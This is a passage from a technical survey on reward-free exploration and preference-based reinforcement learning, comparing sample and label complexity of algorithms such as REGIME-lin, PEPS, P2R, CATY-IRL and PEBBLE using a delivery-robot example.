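| r^(2,2) | Being on bare floor at step 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Each of the last three columns is the feature expectation of one policy. The first two rows need no data. For the third row, suppose the robot has gone left 99 times, reaching carpet 70 times, and right 99 times, reaching carpet 20 times. Least squares with the identity added to the covariance matrix gives weights of 70/100 and 20/100. The learner can then calculate 0.45 for the coin-toss policy, even though the robot has never followed that policy and has seen at most 198 of perhaps a million tiles.

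### Exploring once and evaluating every policy

The first subroutine is the exploration routine of Wang and colleagues, which the robot runs for K episodes with the bonus as its only reward. The learner also stores K sampled starting states, because the robot may not always start in the same state.

The second subroutine evaluates a given policy π for a given linear reward r. It is least-squares value iteration on the stored data, again with a bonus b, but with one change. Where a planner would take the largest estimated value Q̂ over all actions, the learner averages over the actions that π would take:

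V̂(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q̂(s,a).

At the end, the learner averages V̂ over the stored starting states.

As in planning, each step adds between 0 and 2b to the estimate, with high probability. Apart from the error in averaging over starting states, this gives

0 ≤ V̂(π) − V(π) ≤ 2 · (the average total bonus under π).

Exploration has already made the largest total bonus that any policy can collect small, so the estimate is accurate for π too.

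### Why the set of policies matters

The learner searches through Π for the most informative pair of policies, so it has to evaluate every policy in Π from the same data. Planning avoids this difficulty because its value functions are maxima over actions, and a few numbers per step are enough to describe any of them. Here, V̂ depends on π(a | s), which can vary arbitrarily from state to state.

Suppose we change the junction so that, on every tile, the robot can either ring a bell, with features (1,0), or wait, with features (0,1). If a policy goes left, rings on some group G of tiles and waits on the rest, its feature expectation at step 2 is (P(G), 1 − P(G)), where P(G) is the probability of landing in G. To be accurate for every such policy, the learner must know P(G) to within ε for every G, which means learning the landing probabilities to within ε in total variation. That takes about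 M/ε² episodes. Evaluating every possible policy is therefore as hard as meeting the model oracle's guarantee, so Π has to be restricted in some way.

The restriction loses little because every permitted reward function assigns the same reward to ringing on every tile, so policies that treat the tiles differently are of no use here.

Zhan and colleagues measure the size of Π by its covering number 𝒩(ε′), the smallest number of policies in Π such that every policy in Π is within ε′ of one of them. Two policies are within ε′ of each other if, in every state and at every step, their action probabilities differ by at most ε′ in total. The regressions must work for all 𝒩(ε′) policies, so the learner divides the permitted failure probability among them, and the number of episodes therefore depends on log 𝒩(ε′).

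The required ε′ is extremely small. If the estimated values of all K recorded next states shift by e, the fitted prediction can shift by as much as √(dK) · e. A small difference between two policies can therefore grow by a factor of √(dK) at every step, so the proof needs an ε′ that shrinks roughly like (dK)^(−H/2). For H = d = 10, ε = 0.1 and B = R = 1, ε′ is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Only its logarithm matters, but the size of that logarithm still grows in proportion to H.

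### Softmax policies

A log-linear policy chooses actions with probabilities

π(a | s) ∝ exp(⟨ζₕ, φₕ(s,a)⟩),

where ζₕ is a vector of d numbers whose length is at most W. This is also called a softmax policy. Hd numbers describe the whole policy, and a small change to them changes the action probabilities by a small amount in every state at once. Zhan and colleagues prove that

log 𝒩(ε′) ≤ Hd log(12WR/ε′),

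which doesn't involve |S|.

The best policy usually picks one action with certainty, so it isn't log-linear. To show that some log-linear policy comes close, Zhan and colleagues add a small reward for randomness, α times the entropy of the robot's choice at each step. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the best achievable value after that action. In a linear MDP, Q is linear in φ with some weight vector w, so this policy is log-linear with ζ = w/α.

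The entropy of a choice among A actions is at most log A, so the extra reward totals at most αH log A per episode. Choosing α = ε/(H log A) keeps the loss below ε. For ten commands and the values above, α is about 0.0043 and the corresponding W is about 7,600. If one command is better than another by 0.1, the robot picks it 10¹⁰ times as often. If the difference is 0.001, the robot picks it only 1.26 times as often, but the wrong choice hardly matters.

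### The number of episodes

REGIME-lin needs exploration of order

K = H⁹B²R⁴d⁵ log(𝒩(ε′)/δ)/ε²

episodes to come within ε of the best policy in Π. With log-linear policies, the logarithm contributes another Hd, so the bound grows like d⁶, and the returned policy is within 2ε of the best policy overall.

The factors in the formula can be traced through the proof, although Zhan and colleagues don't break it down. Evaluating one policy for every linear reward takes d³H⁶/ε² episodes, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. If each coordinate of φ̂(π) has an error of Rε₀, the inner product with the error in the weights can be off by 2BRH√d · ε₀, and compensating for the factor H√d takes H²d times as many episodes. The accumulated distortion in the choice of pairs, which also occurs in REGIME, multiplies the number of episodes by another Hd. The numbers below are for H = d = 10, B = R = 1 and ε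 = 0.1.

| Source of the factor | Factor | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate values for one policy | d³H⁶/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| From single coordinates to the whole vector | H²d | 10³ |
| Distortion in the choice of pairs | Hd | 10² |
| All log-linear policies at once | Hd log(12WR/ε′) | 2.4 × 10⁴ |

The product is about 2 × 10²⁰ episodes, still without constants and the remaining logarithms. On the same basis, the bound for RAFFLE combined with REGIME was about 10¹⁶ episodes in a low-rank MDP of the same dimension with ten actions. The published bound is therefore larger for the linear MDP, even though the learner knows φ. But it depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, and the learner needs no candidates for μ.

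The last factor is easy to reduce because the theorem holds for any Π. We can choose Π to be a finite grid of log-linear policies, one of which is within ε of the best log-linear policy. However small ε′ is, the covering number of a finite set is at most its size, so its logarithm is at most about 1,600 instead of 24,000. The final guarantee loosens from 2ε to 3ε.

The number of labels is the same as for REGIME, because people's answers are still used only to fit the weights. But in a linear MDP, d must also be large enough to describe the transitions. In the building with 20 zones, people who care about three things must answer enough questions to fit the weights of 20 features, unless the owners can say in advance which three combinations of the features matter.

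### Could a sharper exploration routine take its place?

Hu and colleagues' method needs only about d²H⁴/ε² episodes to prepare for every linear reward, or 10⁸ at the same values. Their theorem can't simply replace the first subroutine, because it guarantees a near-optimal policy for each reward but not an accurate estimate of every policy's value. At the junction, a learner can find out that going left is the better way to reach carpet without finding out whether it works 70% or 60% of the time, and REGIME-lin needs that percentage.

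To evaluate policies, the learner needs data that makes the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) small on average under every policy. The exploration routine in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, which collects less data from rare directions, provides exactly this. Its guarantee on the data mentions neither a reward nor a particular policy, so it should also support policy evaluation. The leading term of the paper's bound is dH⁵(d + log(1/δ))/ε². Dividing δ among the policies of a finite Π turns this into

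dH⁵(d + log|Π|)/ε².

Here log|Π| is added to d, whereas in REGIME-lin's bound the corresponding logarithm multiplies everything else.

The factor of H²d also looks avoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that the value estimates are accurate for all linear rewards at once, but use only the estimates for the Hd artificial rewards. The learner could instead choose any vector φ̂(π) that gives a value within the proven error of the estimate for every linear reward. The true φ(π) is one such vector, and the values given by any other differ from the true values by at most twice the proven error.

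This leaves only the factor of Hd for the choice of pairs. With the finite grid, the total is of order d³H⁷/ε², up to logarithms and lower-order terms. Including the logarithm of the grid size, which is 16, gives about 10¹³ episodes. No published theorem states this bound. If it holds, it is about ten million times smaller than the published one, though still far above the 10⁸ episodes that are enough for planning. Most of the reduction comes from changes to how the learner evaluates policies. After those changes, the better exploration routine saves only about a factor of ten.

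*Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2022) introduces PEDEL, which estimates a policy's feature expectations, meaning its average features at each step, one step at a time from the first step onward. Given an estimate of the average features at step h, a regression on the recorded transitions predicts those at step h + 1. To explore, the learner finds the policy whose estimated average feature vector x is the most uncertain, and gives the robot a reward of (φᵀΛ⁻¹x)² for reaching a feature vector φ. This reward is large when φ would reduce the uncertainty about x. The learner repeats this until the uncertainty is small enough for every policy.

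PEDEL works with a finite set of policies that contains a near-optimal one. The logarithm of the set's size is of order dH. In the worst case PEDEL needs about d²H⁶/ε² episodes, plus lower-order terms. REGIME-lin would need an accuracy of about ε/√(Hd), and substituting this for ε gives d³H⁷/ε² again. But PEDEL assumes that some policy produces features in every direction, and its lower-order terms grow when some direction is hard to reach. PEDEL can also be much faster in easy environments because it uses observed rewards to discard bad policies early, but a learner that explores before any labels are collected can't do this.

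### Computing time

REGIME-lin still has to search for the pair of policies with the largest xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x, now among log-linear policies. Gradient ascent is still possible without P̂, because φ̂(π) changes continuously with ζ, but it can again stop at a local maximum. The last step, as written, also searches all of Π for the policy with the highest estimated value under the learned reward. The learner can avoid this search by planning with least-squares value iteration on the stored data, because the learned reward is linear.

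*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) credits Wu and Sun with the first efficiently implementable algorithm for learning from preferences in linear MDPs.

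## Does exploring before asking save human labels?

In REGIME, people answer all the questions in one batch after the agent has explored. Most earlier preference learners ask while they explore, usually once every two episodes. REGIME needs far fewer labels than they do when the environment has many states and people's preferences depend on few features. But the saving comes from not tying the number of questions to the number of episodes, and a learner can also do that without exploring first.

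### One question for every pair of episodes

Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with LPbRL, an algorithm for tabular MDPs from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). Like REGIME, LPbRL assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model and that total rewards are linear in d known features. In each round, the learner sets aside every policy that another policy clearly beats, given the answers so far. It then picks the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain. The robot runs both, and a person says which trajectory is better. REGIME picks pairs by a similar rule, but it has to consider all policies because it has no answers yet.

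Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret over T rounds by a quantity of order

κd√T + H²√(|S|AdT) + H^(3/2)|S|√(AdT).

The average loss per round is below ε once this sum is below εT. Leaving out the factors of H and the smaller middle term, this takes about

(κ²d² + |S|²Ad)/ε²

rounds, and each round uses one label. Zhan and colleagues find that REGIME needs the same number of trajectory pairs when it uses the tabular exploration method of Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, but only κ²d²/ε² labels. The term |S|²Ad is the cost of learning the transitions, which the robot can do without people.

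With 100 states, A = d = 10, ε = 0.1 and total rewards of at most 1, κ is about 5 and both methods need about 10⁸ pairs of trajectories. LPbRL needs a label for each pair, while REGIME needs about 260,000 labels, nearly 400 times fewer. If every state and action can have a separate reward, d is 1,000 and the saving shrinks to a factor of about 5. The saving also shrinks as κ grows. With d = 10 and total rewards of up to 5, κ is about 150 and REGIME saves less than a third of the labels. These figures leave out H, which appears with a higher power in REGIME's published label count.

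If the learner knows the transitions from the start, LPbRL also needs only about κ²d²/ε² labels. So in these worst-case bounds, choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extends the one-question-per-round approach to general classes of transition models and preference functions. It measures the complexity of a class by its Eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of inputs where, at each input, some two functions in the class can disagree noticeably even though they nearly agree on all the earlier inputs. For linear functions of d features, this is about d. In a linear mixture MDP with D unknown weights and preferences that are linear in d features, the paper's algorithm, PbOP, needs about (D²H + d²)/ε² labels. Here ε measures how far the best policy's chance of beating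 the learner's policy exceeds one half.

They also prove that regret over K rounds must be at least of order (D + d)√K in some environments. Every round in their setting comes with a label, so the bound sets a minimum number of rounds but leaves open whether all of them need a label. It therefore doesn't imply that people have to answer D² questions.

Having people compare n trajectories at once saves the robot more work than it saves the people. Each round gives n(n − 1)/2 pairwise answers, or 45 for n = 10. The bound of Chen and colleagues implies that learning the preferences takes about n times fewer trajectories but roughly the same number of pairwise answers.

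Newer work still often ties labels to episodes. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), a person compares every new trajectory with the same reference trajectory. When the goal is the ordinary average reward, the bound for unknown tabular transitions implies about (κ²d² + H²|S|²A)/ε² labels, so the label count again depends on |S|²A. The paper focuses mainly on an adversary who can flip up to C answers, which adds about κdC to the regret. With κ = 5, d = 10 and one flipped answer in a thousand, the added regret is 0.05 per episode, ignoring constants. Collecting more labels at the same error rate doesn't reduce it. REGIME's guarantee assumes that nobody tampers with the answers.

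### A contest in every state

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents PEPS, an algorithm that needs no reward features. PEPS works backwards from the last step. For each state, it runs EULER with the one-state reward described earlier to bring the robot there. The robot then tries a command and follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. After it does this with two different commands, a person compares the outcomes. A dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options from noisy comparisons, chooses the commands to compare.

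If total rewards are at most 1, PEPS needs about H²|S|A/ε² comparisons, which is 10⁷ for the small building with H = 10. At least on the order of |S|A/ε² comparisons, or 10⁵, are necessary. REGIME can represent the same rewards with d = |S|A, but its label count is then about 3 × 10⁹, even without the factors of H. When every state and action may have its own reward, the interleaved method, PEPS, therefore has the smaller bound. PEPS isolates one decision at a time, while REGIME has to fit all the weights together.

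But PEPS relies on a different assumption about people. Suppose one policy has a higher value than another. Then a random trajectory from the better policy must win more than half its comparisons, by a margin proportional to the difference in value. This can fail under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model when rewards are large and outcomes uncertain. Say one policy earns 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 1. The first is worth twice as much on average, but people prefer its trajectory only

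0.2 · σ(9) + 0.8 · σ(−1) ≈ 42%

of the time. REGIME avoids this problem because it fits a reward to the individual trajectories and averages afterwards.

Xu and colleagues also describe a version of PEPS that builds a policy cover before anyone answers a question. When ε is small, this version needs fewer steps in the environment than the first version, but it needs about H|S|²A/ε² human comparisons, ten times as many as the first version in the small building. The robot still has to run new episodes between questions, because each contest depends on the results of contests at later steps.

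### Asking only when the answer matters

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that an interleaved method can also keep the number of labels independent of the number of states. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and supplies its rewards through an interface called P2R.

The robot first records a reference trajectory. P2R keeps the set of reward functions that fit people's answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, P2R checks whether all the remaining reward functions give nearly the same difference in reward between the new trajectory and the reference. If they do, P2R returns that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the two trajectories many times. P2R converts the share of votes into a reward difference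 by inverting σ, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

With d reward features, the robot has to ask people about only roughly d different trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Each trajectory needs about κ²d/ε₀² answers, where ε₀ is the accuracy with which the learning algorithm must know its rewards. The total is therefore about κ²d²/ε₀² answers, however many episodes the robot runs. For tabular algorithms, ε₀ can be of order ε/H, so with the values above and H = 10 the total is about 3 × 10⁷ labels. The robot needs no more episodes than if it could observe the rewards, and it has to wait for people only about ten times.

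However, P2R requires people to answer the same question about 2.6 million times for each of the ten trajectories. These answers must be independent, so one person can't supply them by repeating an opinion. REGIME needs only one answer for each pair of trajectories. Most learning algorithms also need a reward at every step, so to use one with P2R, people must compare single moments, such as the robot waiting in the canteen and the robot carrying a parcel, instead of whole trajectories.

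Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear MDPs also requests labels selectively. It adds random noise to its estimates, which encourages exploration and keeps planning efficient. After collecting a pair of trajectories, it requests a label only if random draws of the reward weights disagree about the pair by more than a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases the number of labels requested and reduces regret.

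Other results also suggest that comparisons by themselves don't make learning much harder. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same sample complexity guarantee whether the learner sees only the total reward of each trajectory or learns from people's comparisons of trajectories. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) studies comparisons of whole episodes in MDPs with infinitely many features. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) analyses policy-gradient methods and attributes the modest amount of human feedback they need to the efficiency of reward learning itself.

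Careful selection helps explore-first methods too. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the robot explores without rewards, and the learner then picks state-action pairs from the stored data for people to label "good" or "bad". Each time, it chooses the pair on which two plausible models of the labels differ most. This choice doesn't depend on the labels already given, so people can label all the pairs in one batch.

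Kong and Yang's algorithm needs only about Hd²/Δ² labels when people's answers follow a linear or logistic model. Here Δ is the margin by which the probability of a correct answer must always exceed one half. If people are right at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3, and H = d = 10 gives about 11,000 labels. This number doesn't depend on ε because each true reward is either 0 or 1, so the learner knows the rewards exactly once it knows the answer probabilities to within Δ. The margin assumption rules out a case that REGIME allows, in which people compare two almost equally good trajectories and pick the better one only slightly more than half the time.

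The label counts in the table omit logarithms, and the entries for LPbRL and REGIME also omit H. The methods also scale rewards differently, so the formulas are only a rough guide to which method needs fewer labels.

| Method | When people answer | Main assumptions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPS (Xu and colleagues) | During exploration, state by state | Tabular MDP, preferences that follow values | H²\|S\|A/ε² |
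| LPbRL (Pacchiano and colleagues) | After every pair of episodes | Tabular MDP, linear rewards | (κ²d² + \|S\|²Ad)/ε² |
| PbOP (Chen and colleagues) | After every pair of episodes | Linear mixture MDP, linear preferences | (D²H + d²)/ε² |
| P2R (Wang, Liu and Jin) | When plausible rewards disagree | Known σ, linear rewards, tabular learning algorithm | κ²d²H²/ε² |
| Wu and Sun | When random draws disagree | Linear MDP | Set by the threshold |
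| Kong and Yang | In one batch, after exploration | Good or bad labels with margin Δ | Hd²/Δ² |
| REGIME (Zhan and colleagues) | In one batch, after exploration | Model oracle, linear rewards | κ²d²/ε² |

### What exploring first can waste

Wang, Liu and Jin object to learning the whole reward function before the robot starts to optimise it. They argue that, without good existing data, collecting trajectories for reward learning is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning. P2R does not need to solve this problem separately because the learning algorithm already explores.

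In the tabular case, preparing for every reward can take far more episodes than learning with a single known reward, about 10¹⁰ compared with 10⁸ in the small building. If a few early answers show that nobody wants the robot in the basement, an interleaved learner can stop exploring there. It can also stop asking about the basement, as LPbRL does when it sets policies aside. REGIME may use many questions to compare the boiler room with the bicycle cellar, even if both are far worse than the post room. The worst-case bounds don't reflect this difference because they must cover buildings where no policy can be set aside before the end.

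The objection is weaker in linear MDPs, where the best known bounds for hidden and observed rewards differ only by a factor of H. Exploring first is also more attractive if several groups can label the same trajectories. Even in a tabular MDP, rewards that depend on three known features form a narrow class, and a learner that prepared only for these might avoid most of the extra factor of |S|. REGIME can't benefit from this because its oracle has to return an accurate model.

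Kong and Yang ran a small simulation of an easy case, a tabular MDP with linear rewards. Their learner needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it didn't select its questions. With a margin of 0.05, it came within 0.01 after about 2,000 steps in the environment and 150 labels. The simulation shows the benefit of choosing questions well, but it doesn't show whether exploring first is better than interleaving exploration and questions, because it didn't include an interleaved method.

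A learner may also start with stored preferences. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) combines such preferences, given by people of varying competence, with new exploration. The learner samples rewards and transitions from its current posterior and acts on them. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), which introduced one of the first interleaved methods with a theoretical guarantee, takes a similar approach.

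### When the answers are too predictable

For long episodes, the choice between asking early and asking late can matter less than κ. If one trajectory's total reward is higher by x, the share of people who prefer it is σ(x), and this share changes with x at the rate

σ′(x) = 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

For total rewards between 0 and r, κ is therefore 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ. The constant stated for REGIME has 2r in place of r, so it grows much faster as r increases.

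| Largest total reward r | κ from the slope | κ as stated for REGIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 490 million |

Suppose the learner has to determine whether one trajectory is better than another by 9 or by 10. If the difference is 9, about one person in 8,000 picks the worse trajectory, and if it is 10, about one in 22,000 does. The learner has to collect tens of thousands of answers to see a few of these votes, and in practice careless clicks would probably outnumber them.

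After n answers about one pair, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(σ′(x)/n). Dividing by the slope σ′(x) gives an error in x of 1/√(σ′(x)n), which is √(κ/n) in the worst case. Estimating x to within e therefore takes about κ/e² answers. This suggests that the factor κ² in REGIME's bound comes from the analysis, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound has only a factor of κ.

A learner can greatly reduce the number of answers it needs by comparing trajectories of similar quality. Suppose eleven trajectories have total rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Comparing the worst directly with the best takes about 22,000/e² answers to estimate their difference with error e. The learner could instead compare each trajectory with the next and add up the ten estimated differences. Each difference then needs about 51/e² answers to keep the error of the sum at e, so the total is about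 510/e². For larger r, this total grows quadratically in r instead of exponentially.

But the learner has to know which trajectories are close in reward, and it can learn this only from earlier answers, which gives interleaving an advantage. REGIME chooses pairs whose feature expectations are far apart, and these may be the pairs on which everyone agrees.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this advantage to train language models. Its online algorithm repeatedly replaces the policy it compares against with a better one, so that the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. The number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards. The setting is simpler than the robot's, because the model gives one response to each prompt and has no unknown building to explore.

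### Comparing single commands

Zhan and colleagues propose a different remedy, an algorithm called REGIME-action, in which people see one situation and say which of two commands is better there. They assume that people judge each command by its advantage, which is the value of giving that command and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. The advantage is 0 for the best command and negative for the others.

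The new constant is 2 + eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ, where b is the largest loss that a single command can cause. The robot may lose only one unit of reward by taking a wrong turn in a corridor, even if a whole episode is worth 10, because it can turn round. But if it can fall down the stairs with its first command and lose everything, b is as large as r and the new constant is no smaller than the old one.

For H = d = 10, ε = 0.1, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, REGIME's published bound is about 2 × 10¹⁸ labels when r = 10, even with the smaller value of κ. REGIME-action needs about 10⁸ labels for each of the ten steps when b = 1, or about 10⁹ in total. Zhan and colleagues state the result for known transitions and suggest using the model oracle for unknown ones.

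The questions are harder, though. To compare two trajectories, people only have to judge what happened, but to compare "left" and "right" at a junction, they have to know where both corridors lead, whether the lift is working and what a perfect robot would do next. They may instead imagine what this robot would do, and then their answers measure how good each choice is for this robot rather than for a perfect one. PEPS makes a similar comparison easier by having the robot carry out both commands, each followed by its best policy so far, so people can watch the results.

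Having people judge commands also loses part of the intended benefit of exploring first. Advantages depend on the building as well as on people's wishes, so the features have to describe both, and the labels may become invalid after the owners move a wall. A reward learned from whole trajectories would still apply, and the robot would only have to explore again.

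## Where else does reward learning reuse reward-free exploration?

People can also show a robot what they want instead of comparing its trajectories. Suppose the night porter steers the robot by remote control for many episodes. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers which reward the porter was pursuing, assuming that the demonstrated policy, πᴱ, is optimal for the true reward.

### Why demonstrations are not enough

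The demonstrations show which policy the porter likes best, but not how the porter ranks the others. If the robot always ends up in the post room, the porter may like the canteen almost as much or not at all. A reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, because all policies are then equally good. More demonstrations don't solve this, since many rewards would still fit even if the learner knew πᴱ exactly. Lazzati and colleagues study the set of all rewards that fit, called the feasible set.

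Let V(π; r) be the value of policy π under reward r, and V*(r) the highest value that any policy can achieve. A reward r fits if the porter's policy πᴱ is optimal under it, so that V(πᴱ; r) = V*(r). The learner can estimate V(πᴱ; r) from the demonstrations alone, but V*(r) also depends on routes that the porter never took. Suppose the porter always takes the long corridor to the post room, and a candidate reward gives 1 for every step spent in the post room. If there is a quicker way through the kitchen, this candidate doesn't fit, because the best policy would go that way. The learner has to explore to find out whether such a route exists. To judge many candidates, it needs exploration that works for all of them, which reward-free exploration provides.

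### One exceptional tile

Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner estimating the whole feasible set in a linear MDP needs more observations of the expert as the number of states grows.

In their example, an episode lasts one step and starts on one of |S| tiles, chosen uniformly at random. The two commands are "go" and "wait". The only feature is 1 for going and 0 for waiting, so the rewards are θ and 0. If the porter goes on every tile, all rewards with θ ≥ 0 fit. If the porter waits on one tile and goes on the rest, that tile requires θ ≤ 0, so only θ = 0 fits. To tell these two sets of rewards apart, the learner has to find the exceptional tile, which takes on the order of |S| observations even if the learner can pick any tile and see what the porter would do there.

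This example has no transitions to learn. It is difficult because the porter's choices can vary arbitrarily from tile to tile, much as μ can in a linear MDP. Assuming that neighbouring tiles have similar features doesn't help, because it doesn't constrain the porter's choice on each tile. If the learner knew πᴱ everywhere, about H⁵d²/ε² episodes of reward-free exploration would be enough to estimate the feasible set. But the set contains infinitely many rewards, so no practical algorithm could list them.

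### Scoring rewards instead

Lazzati and colleagues therefore give each reward a score,

C(r) = V*(r) − V(πᴱ; r),

which is the amount that the porter's policy would lose if r were the true reward. A reward in the feasible set has a score of 0. In the example with one exceptional tile, the reward θ = 1 has a score of 1/|S|, or one millionth for a million tiles. The feasible set excludes this reward altogether, although it explains nearly everything the porter does. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) presents the idea as a framework for inverse reinforcement learning.

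The score can't remove the basic ambiguity. Lazzati and colleagues describe someone who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

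The first and third candidates score the same, although the third is badly wrong about both soup and cake. This is because the demonstrations show only that the muffin is the best choice. Telling the two candidates apart would require more information, such as a comparison between cake and soup.

CATY-IRL computes the scores. The learner first explores without using rewards or demonstrations. In a linear MDP, it uses the routine of Wagenmaker and colleagues, which collects less data from rare directions. Given a candidate reward r, the learner estimates V*(r) by planning on the stored data and V(πᴱ; r) from the average features in the demonstrations. It accepts the candidate if the difference is at most a threshold Δ.

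With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimated scores are within ε of the true ones. If the learner then sets the threshold Δ to ε, it accepts every reward in the feasible set, and every reward it accepts has a true score of at most 2ε. A higher threshold allows for a porter who sometimes makes mistakes.

The table leaves out logarithms and the dependence on δ. The numbers are for |S| = 100, A = H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

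| Setting | Demonstrations | Number | Exploration episodes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, all rewards | H³\|S\|A/ε² | 10⁸ | H³\|S\|²A/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Tabular, linear rewards | H³d/ε² | 10⁶ | H³\|S\|²A/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Linear MDP | H³d/ε² | 10⁶ | H⁵d²/ε² | 10⁹ |

In tabular MDPs with all rewards, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer exploration episodes in the worst case, so watching the demonstrations before exploring wouldn't improve the worst-case rate. Lazzati and colleagues prove no matching lower bound for linear MDPs and ran no experiments.

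CATY-IRL works in linear MDPs without a model oracle because, for each reward, it needs only the value of the best policy, which it gets from planning, and the value of the porter's policy, which it gets from the demonstrations. REGIME has to predict the feature expectations of every policy it might compare.

### Keeping within limits

Reward-free exploration can also serve as a subroutine when the owners set limits, for example on battery use and noise. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every step produces a vector of k such quantities. Let v(π) be the vector of their average totals over an episode, and let C now be a convex set of acceptable totals. The distance from v(π) to C is

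max [⟨θ, v(π)⟩ − max ⟨θ, x⟩],

where the outer maximum is over vectors θ of length at most 1 and the inner one is over x in C. If the robot uses 7 units of battery, the limit is 5 and the noise is acceptable, the best θ puts all its weight on the battery and the distance is 2.

For a fixed θ, reducing the distance is an ordinary planning problem with the reward −⟨θ, quantities⟩. The robot therefore explores once, and the learner then repeats three steps:

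1. It uses the stored data to plan a policy for the current θ.
2. The robot runs this policy for one episode.
3. The learner adjusts θ to give more weight to quantities that exceed their limits.

The final policy picks one of the planned policies at random for each episode.

This loop takes about H²/ε² episodes, or 10⁴ for H = 10 and ε = 0.1. Exploration with the method of Wang and colleagues takes about 10¹¹ episodes in a linear MDP with d = 10, so the loop adds almost nothing to the total. Miryoosefi and Jin describe this as the first sample-efficient result for constrained problems in linear MDPs. To minimise one quantity while keeping the others within their limits, the learner searches for the lowest limit on that quantity that some policy can meet along with the other limits.

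In a tabular MDP, the learner needs about min{k, |S|}H⁴|S|A/ε² episodes in total, plus a lower-order term. The factor k can replace the extra |S| of reward-free exploration because the learner only has to prepare for rewards that are weighted sums of k quantities. An algorithm designed specifically for constraints needs fewer episodes by a factor of H.

The limits apply only to averages. If the battery limit is 5 units, the final policy may use 2 in half its episodes and 8 in the other half. The robot can also exceed the limits while it explores.

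*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) presents SWEET, a method for keeping average cost below a limit during exploration. The robot starts with a policy that the owners know is below the limit by some margin. It follows this policy with occasional random actions, and the learner builds a transition model and a bound on the model's error under each policy. The learner then admits other policies if their estimated cost plus this error bound is below the limit. The robot explores with the admitted policy that has the largest error bound. After exploration, the owners can choose any reward and a new limit.

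Exploring only with safe policies can be enough because a risky policy becomes safe on average if the robot uses it rarely. Suppose the cost of an episode is at most 1 and the margin is 0.1. The robot can use any policy in a tenth of its episodes and the known safe policy in the rest. The error bound for the risky policy alone is then at most ten times the bound for this mixture. In tabular and low-rank MDPs, SWEET needs no more episodes than comparable methods without constraints, up to constant factors. But a policy that sends the robot down the stairs once in a thousand episodes may still count as safe, because the limit is on the average cost.

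### From theorems to trained robots

Practical systems use some of the same ideas but replace the theoretical algorithms with neural networks and heuristics. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) is an early example. A simulated robot first explores for 10,000 steps with an artificial reward that is high when its state is far from the states it has already visited. A teacher then compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the learner trains neural networks on these comparisons to predict rewards. Whenever the networks change, the learner recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. The robot continues to practise while the teacher compares more clips, so only the first stage is reward-free.

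On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE did as well with 1,400 labels per task as the same learning algorithm did with access to the true reward. The labels came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. In separate tests, the researchers compared clips themselves, and taught one simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and another to wave a leg with 200.

The first stage improved PEBBLE's results on a four-legged walking task, and adding it to an earlier preference learner improved that method on two of the three tasks. Lee and colleagues explain that a robot starting with random movements gives the teacher little worth comparing.

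Later systems kept this reward-free stage. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for all the methods it compares and changes what happens afterwards. Its learner picks clips in which the robot moves a lot and in clearly different directions, so that people can compare them easily. It also rewards the robot for reaching rarely visited states that resemble those in the labelled clips. On six simulated manipulation tasks with 250 to 1,000 labels each, the best version succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. Since both had the same reward-free stage, the improvement came from the later stages, where people's answers could guide exploration.

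### Learning features before preferences

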